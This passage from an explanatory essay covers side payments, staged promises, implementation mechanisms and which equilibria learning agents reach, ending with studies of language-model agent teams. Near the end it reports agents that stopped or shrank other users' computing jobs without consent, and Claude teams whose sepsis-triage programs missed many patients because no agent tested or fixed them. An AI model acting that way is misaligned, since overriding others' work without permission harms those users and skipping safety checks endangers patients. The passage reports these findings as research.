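| **Game 2** | 18% | 68% | 60% |
| **Game 3** | 11% | 43% | 29% |

Offers made cooperation roughly three to four times as common, but even suitable offers often failed to produce it. Results were worst in Game 3, the only one of the three games in which mutual defection can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

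The size of the offers affected cooperation in ways the theory doesn't predict. When at least one player's offer left the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator, the probability of mutual cooperation fell by 32 percentage points. Charness and colleagues suggest that such an offer may feel like an offer of nothing, since all the gain goes to the player who makes it. In the running example, the predicted offer of 2 leaves the other agent indifferent, so offering a little more would be sensible. In Game 1, equal offers led to mutual cooperation 77 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when the offers widened the gap between the players' payoffs from cooperating.

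### When agents can promise anything

Varian's agents can promise payments only for the other agent's cooperation. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied agents who can promise payments for any combination of actions. These agents can also use payments to commit themselves to bad actions, so the added freedom may not make good agreements easier to reach.

Suppose B offers A 2 for cooperating, as before. A replaces its own offer with two promises. It will pay B 10 if A itself cooperates, and 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. The game becomes:

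| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −5, 11 | −8, 13 |
| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A now always defects, because cooperating would leave it much worse off. B's best response is to cooperate, which gives it 1.1 rather than 1. A gets 3.9 instead of 3 without paying the 10, and W falls to 5. Offers of 2 each are therefore no longer an equilibrium if the agents can make unrestricted promises.

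Side payments can prevent a good outcome that agents would have reached without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2 respectively, which is the highest total and an equilibrium. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. Now suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver then always does better by going straight, so the second has to swerve to avoid a crash, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Jackson and Wilkie found games with an efficient outcome in which every equilibrium is inefficient once agents can make such payments.

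### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues let agents promise payments in rounds, with a small cap on how much each agent can promise per round. The payments depend on the outcome of the game, and an agent can promise either to pay other agents or to destroy the money. Promises are public and binding. After each round, all agents vote on whether to continue. If any agent votes to stop, no more promises are made and the game starts.

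In the running example, suppose the cap is 0.25. In every round, each agent promises to destroy another 0.25 of its own payoff if it defects alone. After eight rounds, a lone defector gets 3 instead of 5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If either agent skips a promise or votes to stop early, both defect and get 1 each. This threat remains credible throughout because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1 less than if it also defected, and no single round of promises can make up that much.

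The threat also allows the agents to share gains that a single round of promises might leave with one of them. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two agents get 0 each if both choose the first option, 10 and −3 if both choose the second, and −2 each if their choices differ. With only one round of promises, agent 1 has no reason to pay more than 1, which is enough to make the second option worth choosing for agent 2. Agent 2 would then end up with −2, worse than the original 0. With a cap of 1 per round, agent 1 can promise 1 in each of six rounds, and they finish with 4 and 3. If agent 1 stops paying early, both agents return to the first option.

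The general theorem applies to any equilibrium of the original game that survives small changes in the payoffs, as most do. For any division of the highest possible W that gives every agent more than it gets in that equilibrium, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the staged game produces exactly that division if the cap is small enough. If agents can only destroy money, not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that all of them prefer to the original equilibrium, but such an outcome may not have the highest W.

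Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't ensure that agents will converge on a good equilibrium. Agents might not discover such an intricate procedure on their own, so Geffner and colleagues provide explicit procedures. Agents may also disagree about the division, since in the running example the theorem covers 4.9 and 1.1 as well as 3 each. Geffner and colleagues answer that agents can agree on a default division. The promises may also create new inefficient equilibria, but they argue that these stay close to the old ones because any agent can stop after the first round. They also cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned.

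Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, however. If both agents promise nothing, vote to stop and defect, neither gains by changing its strategy alone. A single vote ends the promises, and the 0.25 cap that prevents A from exploiting B is also too low for A to buy B's cooperation. Staged promises therefore implement mutual cooperation only partially, whereas Varian's mechanism implements it fully with the standard payoffs.

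### Challenges and fines

Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, staged mechanisms let a designer implement many rules that fail Maskin monotonicity, as John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988.

Suppose a seller owns an item worth either 20 or 10 to a buyer and nothing to the seller. The buyer and seller know its value, but the designer doesn't. The rule sets the price at 2 less than the value, so 18 or 8, which rewards a seller who has made the item more valuable. This rule is not monotonic. When the value rises from 10 to 20, trade at 8 doesn't fall in either party's ranking of outcomes, so monotonicity would require 8 to remain an acceptable price, but the rule sets the price at 18.

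Maskin and Sjostrom describe a two-stage mechanism similar to Moore and Repullo's, which works like this for the sale:

1. The buyer and the seller each report the value. If the reports match, they trade at 2 less than the reported value.
2. If the reports differ, the buyer pays a fine of 30 and may then buy the item for 15. Buying confirms a value of 20, and refusing confirms a value of 10. The seller receives 20 if the buyer's choice confirms the seller's report, and otherwise pays a fine of 30. A third party keeps whatever money is left over.

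The buyer pays the fine whatever it does in the second stage, so it buys for 15 if the item is worth 20 and refuses if it is worth 10. When the item is worth 20, the first stage therefore looks like this, with the buyer's payoff first:

| | Seller reports 20 | Seller reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports 20** | 2, 18 | −25, −30 |
| **Buyer reports 10** | −25, 20 | 12, 8 |

The seller does better by reporting 20 whatever the buyer reports, and the buyer then does better by agreeing. If both had planned to report 10, the seller would get 20 rather than 8 by challenging the lie. When the item is worth 10, the same reasoning makes 10 the only equilibrium report. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium.

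The order of moves is essential. If the buyer could commit to refusing the item at 15 even when it is worth 20, a challenge would fail and the seller would go along with the lie. The lie is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, as Maskin's theorem requires. Subgame perfection excludes it because a buyer that has already lost the fine would rather buy and gain 5.

In general, some agent must rank two outcomes differently in the two states, but neither has to be the outcome the rule selects, as long as a sequence of choices leads to a test between them. Maskin and Sjostrom report that a condition of this kind, combined with no veto power, is enough with three or more agents. The two-stage mechanism also works for two agents if they have money, a test exists for every pair of states, and the rule selects one outcome in each state and never requires unlimited payments.

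### Slight uncertainty about the state

Aghion and co-authors showed in 2012 that these mechanisms are fragile when agents are even slightly uncertain about the state.

This can happen in the sale. Suppose the buyer misjudges the value once in a thousand times and the seller once in ten thousand, with both values equally likely beforehand. Each plans to report 10 whatever it sees. If the item is worth 20 and both see this, the seller can challenge the buyer's lie by reporting 20. The buyer didn't expect that report, so it has to guess the reason for it. Suppose it concludes that the seller saw 10 and reported 20 by mistake. The buyer itself saw 20, but the seller's observations are more reliable, so the odds are about ten to one that the value is 10. The buyer therefore values the item at about 10.9 and refuses to pay 15. The challenge fails and costs the seller 30. A seller that foresees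 this doesn't challenge, so the price is always 8.

The errors can be as small as we like, as long as the seller makes fewer of them than the buyer. The buyer's conclusion about the slip is strange but not irrational, because the theory doesn't restrict how the buyer interprets a report that should never occur. The results that Chen and colleagues cite imply that no other set of stages would remove the difficulty for a rule that isn't monotonic.

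### Retaliation and kindness

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) tested mechanisms of this kind on people and found that social preferences, such as a wish to retaliate, disrupt the mechanisms.

Retaliation is tempting in the sale because it costs the seller ten times as much as it costs the buyer. A buyer that has lied and been challenged gets −25 if it buys and −30 if it refuses. Refusing costs the buyer 5, but it costs the seller 50, because the seller pays 30 instead of receiving 20. A buyer that values each unit of the seller's loss at more than 0.1 will therefore refuse. If the seller expects this, it won't challenge, and the lie will go unpunished.

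The designer can make retaliation less attractive by reducing how much the seller's payoff depends on the buyer's choice. Suppose the seller receives 19 if the buyer's choice confirms its report and 7 if it doesn't. Truth-telling is still the seller's best choice in both states, but the buyer now retaliates only if it values each unit of the seller's loss at more than about 0.42. However, this leaves a smaller margin for error, since a seller that wrongly challenges a true report of 10 now loses only 1.

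Kindness can also keep a seller from challenging a false report. When both agents report 10 for an item worth 20, a challenge under the original fines raises the seller's payoff by 12 and lowers the buyer's by 37. A seller that gives the buyer's payoff more than about a third of the weight of its own will not challenge. If both agents care only about W, neither has a reason to challenge, because the price doesn't affect the total and the fines reduce it. Training agents to value welfare can therefore disable a mechanism that works for selfish agents, if the rule concerns how they divide the gains.

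### Renegotiating a bad outcome

The fines in the sale work only if the agents would have to pay them. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) study what happens if agents can abandon the mechanism and agree on something better when its outcome is bad for both.

In Maskin and Moore's simplest example, agent 1 always prefers a to c and c to b. The designer wants a in the first state and b in the second. Agent 2 shares the designer's preference between a and b in each state, so the designer can let it choose between them. But agent 2's favourite in the first state is c. If it chooses b in that state, both agents would rather have c, and they may agree to switch. Agent 2 will then choose b in order to get c. Maskin and Moore prove that if the agents always switch from b to c in this state, no mechanism can implement the designer's rule.

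Renegotiation also makes the test in the sale fail. If the buyer refuses to pay 15, the item stays with a seller who has no use for it, so the two have reason to bargain. Suppose they settle on a price of half the buyer's value. A buyer who values the item at 20 then gains 10 by refusing and bargaining but only 5 by buying at 15, so the buyer refuses in both states. Lowering the test price to 7.5 would restore the test. The fines are harder to preserve, because the buyer and the seller could both gain by agreeing to cancel payments to a third party. Maskin and Moore likewise conclude that losing effective punishments is usually more serious than losing the difference in preferences that a test relies on.

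Maskin and Moore show what this means for a seller who can raise an item's value by investing in it. Suppose an investment of 6 would raise the value from 10 to 20. A contract could set a price just below 20 and let the buyer refuse delivery. But the buyer would refuse even if the seller had invested, and then bargain the price down to 10. Without the investment they would settle on 5, so investing earns the seller only 5 more and costs 6. Maskin and Moore prove that if both are risk-neutral and split the gains from bargaining equally, no contract between them lets the seller recover more than half of the value it adds.

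Adding a third agent helps fines survive renegotiation. A fine paid to that agent wastes nothing, so the three agents can't all gain by cancelling it. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the general positive results seem to survive renegotiation when there are at least three agents and the outcomes include goods or money.

Staged promises have a similar weakness. After a missed promise, both agents are supposed to defect and get 1 each, but they would both do better by forgiving the lapse and carrying on. An agent that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its promises.

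Maskin has argued that fully rational parties ought to be able to bind themselves not to renegotiate, and Moore has argued against this. Whether AI agents can do so depends partly on who executes the payments. A platform could refuse to cancel a fine even if both agents asked, but it would also have to prevent them from compensating each other elsewhere.

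## Which equilibrium learning agents reach

A game's equilibria are the combinations of behaviour that a group of agents could settle into. Trained agents find their behaviour by trial and error, so where they settle depends on how they learn. An equilibrium that learners never reach has little effect, whether it is good or bad.

A shared reward doesn't determine which equilibrium learning agents reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a game with one common payoff is a single decision problem for a central planner who picks everyone's actions. It is not a single decision problem for agents that learn separately, because each picks only its own action while the others are still changing theirs.

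### The climbing game

The standard example comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents choose among three actions each, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Leaving randomised choices aside, the equilibria are a0 with b0, worth 11, and a1 with b1, worth 7. The agents don't know the table. Each keeps a running estimate Q of what each of its actions earns, and after taking action a and receiving reward r it updates the estimate:

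Q(a) ← Q(a) + η (r − Q(a))

Here η is a small step size that shrinks over time. The agent picks each action a with probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where T is the temperature. When T is high, the choice is almost random, and as T falls, the agent more often picks the action with the highest Q(a).

At the start, then, each agent is learning what its actions earn against a partner that behaves almost at random:

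| | Average reward for A | | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | −6.3 | **b0** | −6.3 |
| **a1** | −7.7 | **b1** | −5.7 |
| **a2** | 3.7 | **b2** | 1.7 |

The two actions that make up the best outcome look terrible to the agents because the partner's exploration repeatedly results in −30. Both agents therefore settle on a2 and b2, which earn 5. That isn't an equilibrium, and B eventually notices that b1 earns 6 against a2. A then notices that a1 earns 7 against b1. In Claus and Boutilier's run of 2,500 rounds, the learners followed this path and stopped at 7. To get from 7 to 11, both would have to switch together. If B divides its play between b0 and b1, a0 becomes A's best action only when B plays b0 more than 77 per cent of the time.

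The best outcome withstands moderate exploration once the agents reach it. If both agents play it but explore with probability ε, split evenly between the other two actions, a0 remains A's best action as long as ε is below about 35 per cent. But exploration starts well above that level, and by the time it has fallen, the agents have moved to other actions.

Claus and Boutilier argue that learners of this kind will almost surely converge to some equilibrium, provided they try every action infinitely often and their exploration decreases toward zero, but the result does not determine which one. In a second game with two best outcomes, the agents earn 10 if they aim for the same one, earn 2 if both play safe, and incur a penalty if they aim for different ones. The agents became less likely to reach a best outcome as the penalty grew.

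### Learners that know more

Claus and Boutilier found that agents who could see each other's actions and learn the value of every combination separately performed much like agents who could not. The first group eventually learns that a0 with b0 is worth 11, but each agent still weights every combination by how often its partner has played that way, so a0 looks bad if the partner never plays b0.

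Optimism helped. If each agent judges an action by the best reward it could lead to, a0 and b0 look best from the start. Pure optimism did poorly in the penalty game, where the agents couldn't tell which of the two best outcomes to aim for. When they combined optimism with their beliefs about what the partner was likely to do, they reached a best outcome every time in a preliminary test with a penalty of 10.

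Modern methods often train agents with a "centralised critic", a component that scores all the agents' actions together during training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game this gives each agent the same expected update as a separate critic for each agent would. The centralised critic's scores can reflect that a0 and b0 work well together, but each agent's update averages those scores over the partner's current behaviour. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test, and reports that many algorithms get stuck at the safer outcomes.

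The result in the climbing game depends on its third action. In a game where two agents have two actions each, the reward from a mismatch may be the same whichever agent causes it. Against a partner that chooses evenly, the action belonging to the better matched outcome then always has the higher average reward, since both actions have the same mismatch reward. Whiff and Poof would therefore learn to push. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator loses 4, agents that value W would learn to cooperate, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium for them.

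That reassuring result depends on agents starting close to random play. Agents built on language models already favor some actions before they start learning. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, if both agents begin by cooperating less than a sixth of the time, defecting gives each the higher W, and both will learn to keep defecting.

### Prosocial learners in the stag hunt

When agents begin with different goals, making them care about each other can change where learning leads. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) studied this in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. An example with invented payoffs:

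| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A selfish hunter prefers stag only if its partner hunts stag more than 75 per cent of the time. While the partner is still exploring and chooses each option half the time, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2, so selfish learners drift to hare. An agent that values the pair's total payoff prefers stag once its partner hunts stag more than 37.5 per cent of the time, so it drifts to stag.

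For the selfish hunters, hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which roughly means it is the safer choice when an agent is unsure what its partner will do. According to Garrido-Merchán, one known failure of independent learning is that noisy learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with higher payoffs. If the hunters value the total payoff instead, hunting stag becomes the safer choice as well as the better one.

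Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making even one agent prosocial raised the chance that the group reached the good outcome, including in games where the agents learned from raw pixels. The example suggests that this happens because the prosocial hunter settles on stag first, and the selfish one then does better by joining it. The prosocial agent also ends up with more for itself.

*D3C* (2020), by Gemp and colleagues, lets agents learn how much weight to give one another's losses. Each agent mixes its own losses with those of the others and adjusts the mixture to reduce an estimated upper bound on the price of anarchy. The method improved results in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a traffic network and several larger environments. In the running example, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only if the agents put at least 40 per cent of the weight on their partner's payoff, the same threshold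 as λ = 2.

Both methods work by changing agents' goals, so they have nothing to change in the climbing game, where the agents already share every reward. These agents lack a way to change their actions together, and the later results on centralised critics suggest that pooling information during training doesn't provide one either.

### Learning inside a mechanism

A mechanism designer also has to ask which equilibrium learning agents will reach. Theorists proved that their mechanisms have the right equilibria, but for a long time few asked whether agents adjusting by trial and error would reach those equilibria.

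Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, tested several mechanisms against very simple learners. Occasionally, an agent reconsiders its message and may switch to any that would do at least as well against the others' current messages, but never to one that would do worse.

Under somewhat stronger conditions than Maskin's, these learners reach a desirable outcome with probability one, and then stay there, in a slightly modified version of his canonical mechanism, which critics had called too complicated for real people. The much-criticised integer game helps. While the agents disagree, one of them always has a reason to name a higher number and change the outcome, so they can't get stuck in disagreement. They keep changing their messages until they happen to agree, and only an agreement on the truth lasts.

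Cabrales also replaced the integer game with a punishment that everyone dislikes. The new mechanism does not achieve full implementation because it has many bad equilibria. But these are all unstable, and the learners still end up at a desirable outcome. A mechanism designer may therefore not need full implementation when the agents learn.

It can also demand too little, if it relies on a stricter idea of equilibrium than Nash's. In a 1994 mechanism by Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, each agent reports its own preferences, then a neighbour's, and then the whole state several times over. Small fines punish mismatches. The mechanism can implement almost any rule, on the assumption that agents discard every message that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Cabrales shows how learners can drift away from the truth:

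1. All agents report truthfully. One of them then misreports its own preferences, which costs it nothing because that report matters only when the later reports conflict.
2. Its neighbour now faces a fine for contradicting it, and so changes its own report to match.
3. The remaining agents face fines for departing from the new version of the state, and they follow one report at a time.

By the end, everyone reports a false state. The learners can drift in this way from the truth to any false state and back, so the outcome need not settle. Virtual implementation faces a trade-off, because the incentives to report the truth weaken as the probability of the right outcome approaches one.

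### Converging to a lie

Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that learners in a mechanism by Tomas Sjöström can settle on a false report instead of just passing through it. Three players must divide one unit of a good. Players 1 and 2 always want more of it. Player 3 ideally wants either a third or a half, and the designer doesn't know which. The rule gives player 3 a half when player 3 wants a third, and a third when player 3 wants a half, so player 3 would like to mislead the designer.

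All three players report player 3's type at the same time. Telling the truth never hurts player 3, and it helps if the other two disagree. If player 3 tells the truth for this reason, the other two do best to tell the truth as well.

But lying is also an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 both lie, and player 3 tells the truth no more than three-sevenths of the time, nobody gains by changing strategy. Cabrales and Ponti consider learning in which more successful strategies grow faster. As players 1 and 2 learn to avoid contradicting each other, the disagreements that reward player 3's honesty become rare. Player 3's incentive to be honest can fade before it tells the truth often enough to make the others return to honesty, so from some starting points the group converges to the lying equilibrium.

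The result depends on how strongly agents respond to small differences. If they always move towards their exact best reply, however slight its advantage, they reach the truth from any starting point where all the messages are in use. A little random experimentation also usually helps, but the lie can remain stable if half of the other players' experiments are truthful and fewer than about 2.2 per cent of player 3's are truthful.

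The problem in both mechanisms comes from ties, which the slight preference for honesty discussed earlier would break. Cabrales and Serrano (2011) similarly suggest in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* that agents in their own mechanism could quickly drift to the truth if lying slightly lowered their payoffs.

Cabrales and Serrano also study which rules a designer can implement when agents keep moving to better responses. The key condition, quasimonotonicity, is closely related to Maskin monotonicity. It requires a desirable outcome to stay desirable when the state changes if, for every agent, everything strictly worse than that outcome stays strictly worse. With at least three agents, the condition is sufficient for implementation if each agent also has some outcome strictly worse than every desirable one.

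When all agents value W, both conditions hold as long as there are at least two outcomes and each state has a single best one. They can fail if outcomes tie. If x and y are equally good in one state and y is slightly better in the next, no outcome that was strictly worse than x has overtaken it, so quasimonotonicity would require x to stay desirable. Maskin's own condition doesn't require this, because y has risen above x in everyone's ranking.

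Cabrales and Serrano cite an encouraging laboratory experiment with people, in which a mechanism similar to theirs produced the desired outcome 80 per cent of the time.

### A mechanism built for learners

*Correlated equilibrium implementation* designs the mechanism to suit the learning process. It targets correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' choices may depend on each other, as they do when drivers obey a traffic light. A probability distribution over combinations of messages is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, when told which message it is supposed to send, would gain by sending another.

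Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a mechanism has more of them to get right. Even so, the condition on the rule is unchanged. With two or more agents, a designer who can use lotteries and payments can implement a rule that picks one outcome per state if and only if the rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Each agent submits two reports on everyone's preferences.
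2. The mechanism draws a proposer and a checker at random. They may be the same agent.
3. The proposer's second report names a state. If the checker's first report about itself raises no challenge, the outcome is the one the rule selects for that state.
4. If there is a challenge, the checker gets a test outcome, which it would want only if the proposer's report about it were false. With a small probability it is replaced by a lottery that rewards agents for reporting their own preferences truthfully.
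5. An agent pays a large fine if another agent challenges its second report, and a smaller but still substantial one if another agent's first report contradicts what it said about itself. A tiny fine gives agents a reason to describe each other correctly.

Monotonicity ensures that every harmful lie has a whistle-blower. If the whistle-blower is another agent, the liar expects the large fine. If the whistle-blower is the liar, the other agents' reports expose the lie. In equilibrium, therefore, no lie changes the outcome and nobody pays.

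The simulation models a sale in which the seller's cost is 2 or 8 and the buyer's value is 12 or 20. The price should be 6 if both are low and 10 otherwise. Suppose the cost is 8, but both agents report that cost and value are low. The seller loses 2 by trading at 6. It can instead ask to sell half a unit for 3, losing only 1. A seller with a cost of 2 would never ask for this, since it would earn 2 instead of 4.

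The agents in the simulation use regret matching. Each agent works out how much more each alternative message would have earned in past rounds (its regret) and sends messages with larger regrets more often. The agents settled on the truth in about 200 rounds, compared with typically 2,500 or more under a mechanism that Chen and colleagues had designed for Nash equilibrium and about 5,000 under a version of virtual implementation.

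Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that if every agent uses regret matching, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Since every correlated equilibrium of the mechanism gives the right outcome, the share of rounds with a wrong outcome falls towards zero. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and it assumes that the same agents play repeatedly in the same state.

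It also requires a kind of regret that checks, for each message an agent has used, whether another would have done better on those same rounds. The formula printed with the simulation checks only whether one fixed message would have done better overall. That weaker test leads to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, which the theorem about the mechanism doesn't cover. Garrido-Merchán notes that researchers often say learners have reached correlated equilibria when they have only reached coarse ones. The simulated agents did find the truth, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for the rule as printed.

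Regret matching doesn't guarantee that agents reach the better equilibrium in the unmodified climbing game, because the inferior equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. As with the staged mechanisms, agents that care only about W may not respond to the fines as selfish agents do.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

Instead of prompting a language model to care about others, designers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward was utilitarian and equalled the two players' combined payoff. Another was deontological and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the learned strategies carried over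 to other simple games.

This is evidence that training can give agents a social ordering, at least in small games. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because agents that value the total payoff have no bad equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma like the running example.

Coordination is harder for copies of one model when they need to take different roles, as noted earlier. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put nine copies in a group that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. The experiment gave the agents no number, the same number, or a different number each:

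| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sol (OpenAI)** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini (Google)** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The agents sent nearly the same share of requests to the most popular option whether they had the same number or different ones. Different numbers helped because they split up the agents within each group. The agents' preferences were the same in both cases, so these models had fallen short because they failed to coordinate. Different numbers didn't help Anthropic's Haiku, which chose the same option in every condition.

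### Teams with one goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams in which every member ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same stated goals. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so each program showed which one its makers had favoured.

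Each team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight coders, who couldn't talk to each other. With about 30 runs per condition, teams built programs that caught far fewer cases than the single agent's did for three of the five models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted how a team would behave from how the model behaved alone or from how a team behaved on another task.

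Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, discover that it missed patients, or fix the problem once they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the recommender task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

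Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on one task. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead plus a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead also raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

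The model and the stated goals were the same throughout, so the developer hadn't given the team worse goals than the single agent. The failure also doesn't look like the bad equilibrium in Whiff and Poof, where neither agent could improve matters alone, because any coder could have run the finished program, seen the missed patients and edited the code. If the coders had cared only about the team's goals, at least one of them should have done so. They acted more as if staying within their own assignment were a goal in itself, which is often what a developer wants from an agent that follows instructions. The safety lead's assignment covered the whole system, so that agent could pursue the team's goals without leaving its assignment.

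The safety score also measures only one side of the trade-off, since teams that caught fewer cases generally spent less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between the two as the right one. Their results show that teams chose a different balance, but calling it worse depends on accepting the single agent's as the benchmark.

### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose goals did differ. Each agent served its own user, and all the users drew on one resource. The comparison was with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages:

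| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders or bookings in which one user had made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

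The users' conflicting goals may not explain the failures, because each agent in a team, unlike a coordinator, also starts with only part of the information and has to act alongside others. The remedies that worked in each setting give a better idea of what went wrong there.

In the merge queue, the agents mostly lacked a common ordering, and on their own they often merged less valuable changes first. When Opus 5 agents learned the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97 per cent of the best value without a leader. A priority list does more than a shared concern for W would, because it also determines who goes first.

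With the computing budget, both goals and coordination affected the results. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Those episodes usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, even though the behaviour looks like conflict. The problem in larger groups was closer to passivity. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise total value improved the Claude teams at every size, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator.

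In the clinic, agents failed mainly because they offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list when they should have moved a routine appointment. With instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, which was higher than the coordinator's rate without those instructions. Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other, but could still read shared patient notes, succeeded more often than those that could message, at 81 per cent against 70 on the episodes that both played.

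The group orders failed largely because of timing. In at least 94 per cent of completed team episodes, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message by then only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages led 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 episodes to succeed, compared with 46 per cent when the episodes were rerun unchanged. In both cases the agents had the same goals and were equally free to ignore what they read.

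## Rules that cannot distinguish every situation, tested on language-model agents

Fines, side payments and staged promises all depend on something a court or platform can check. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover some situations or actions that matter, for example because nobody could prove afterwards what happened. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone are not enough, based on a theorem about incomplete contracts and experiments with language models.

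### One contract for wet and dry years

An example with invented payoffs shows the problem. Two agents draw water from a shared reservoir, and each can take a small or a large amount. In a dry year, the payoffs are those of the running example, with taking a small amount counted as cooperation and taking a large amount as defection. In a wet year there is plenty for both, so an agent gets 4 from taking a large amount and 3 from taking a small amount, whatever the other does. Dry and wet years are equally likely. The agents know which kind of year it is, but the contract can't refer to it.

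| | W in a wet year | W in a dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agents, no limit** | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| **Selfish agents, large amounts banned** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Best possible** | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Agents that cared only about W would take large amounts in wet years and small ones in dry years, so they would average 7 without any contract.

Huang and colleagues call a group of states that a contract can't tell apart a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of choices is best in all of its states, as with wet and dry years. The cooperation gap of a mechanism M is the average loss that remains when selfish agents play under it:

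Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)]

Here W\*(ω) is the highest possible W in state ω, W̄(M, ω) is W in the best equilibrium under M, and E is the average over states. For the ban on large amounts, the gap is 7 − 6 = 1.

Other contracts can close this gap without mentioning the weather. Suppose agent A sets a limit that binds both agents. In a wet year A allows large amounts, because that gives it 4 rather than 3. In a dry year it allows only small amounts, because that gives it 3 rather than 1. The contract relies on A knowing the state, much as Alice and Bob's grid relied on them knowing it.

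Fining an agent 3 for taking a large amount when the other takes a small one also reduces the gap to zero, but only because Huang and colleagues measure the gap at the best equilibrium. In either kind of year, it is an equilibrium for both agents to take small amounts, and also for both to take large amounts. The agents would average 7 if they always reached the better equilibrium and 4 if they always reached the worse one. The fine therefore achieves partial but not full implementation.

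### The theorem and its key assumption

A setting is strictly incontractible if, under every available mechanism, there is some chance of a state in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. Huang and colleagues prove that in such a setting, the cooperation gap is above zero for every available mechanism. In states where no best outcome is an equilibrium, even the best equilibrium has a lower W than the best outcome. In the other states it can't have a higher one, so there is a loss on average.

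Most of the conclusion is already in the assumption, so the theorem is only as useful as our grounds for thinking that the assumption holds. An incontractible cell is not enough, as A's limit on water shows. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues give two conditions that are enough in a strict social dilemma, where defecting always pays the individual:

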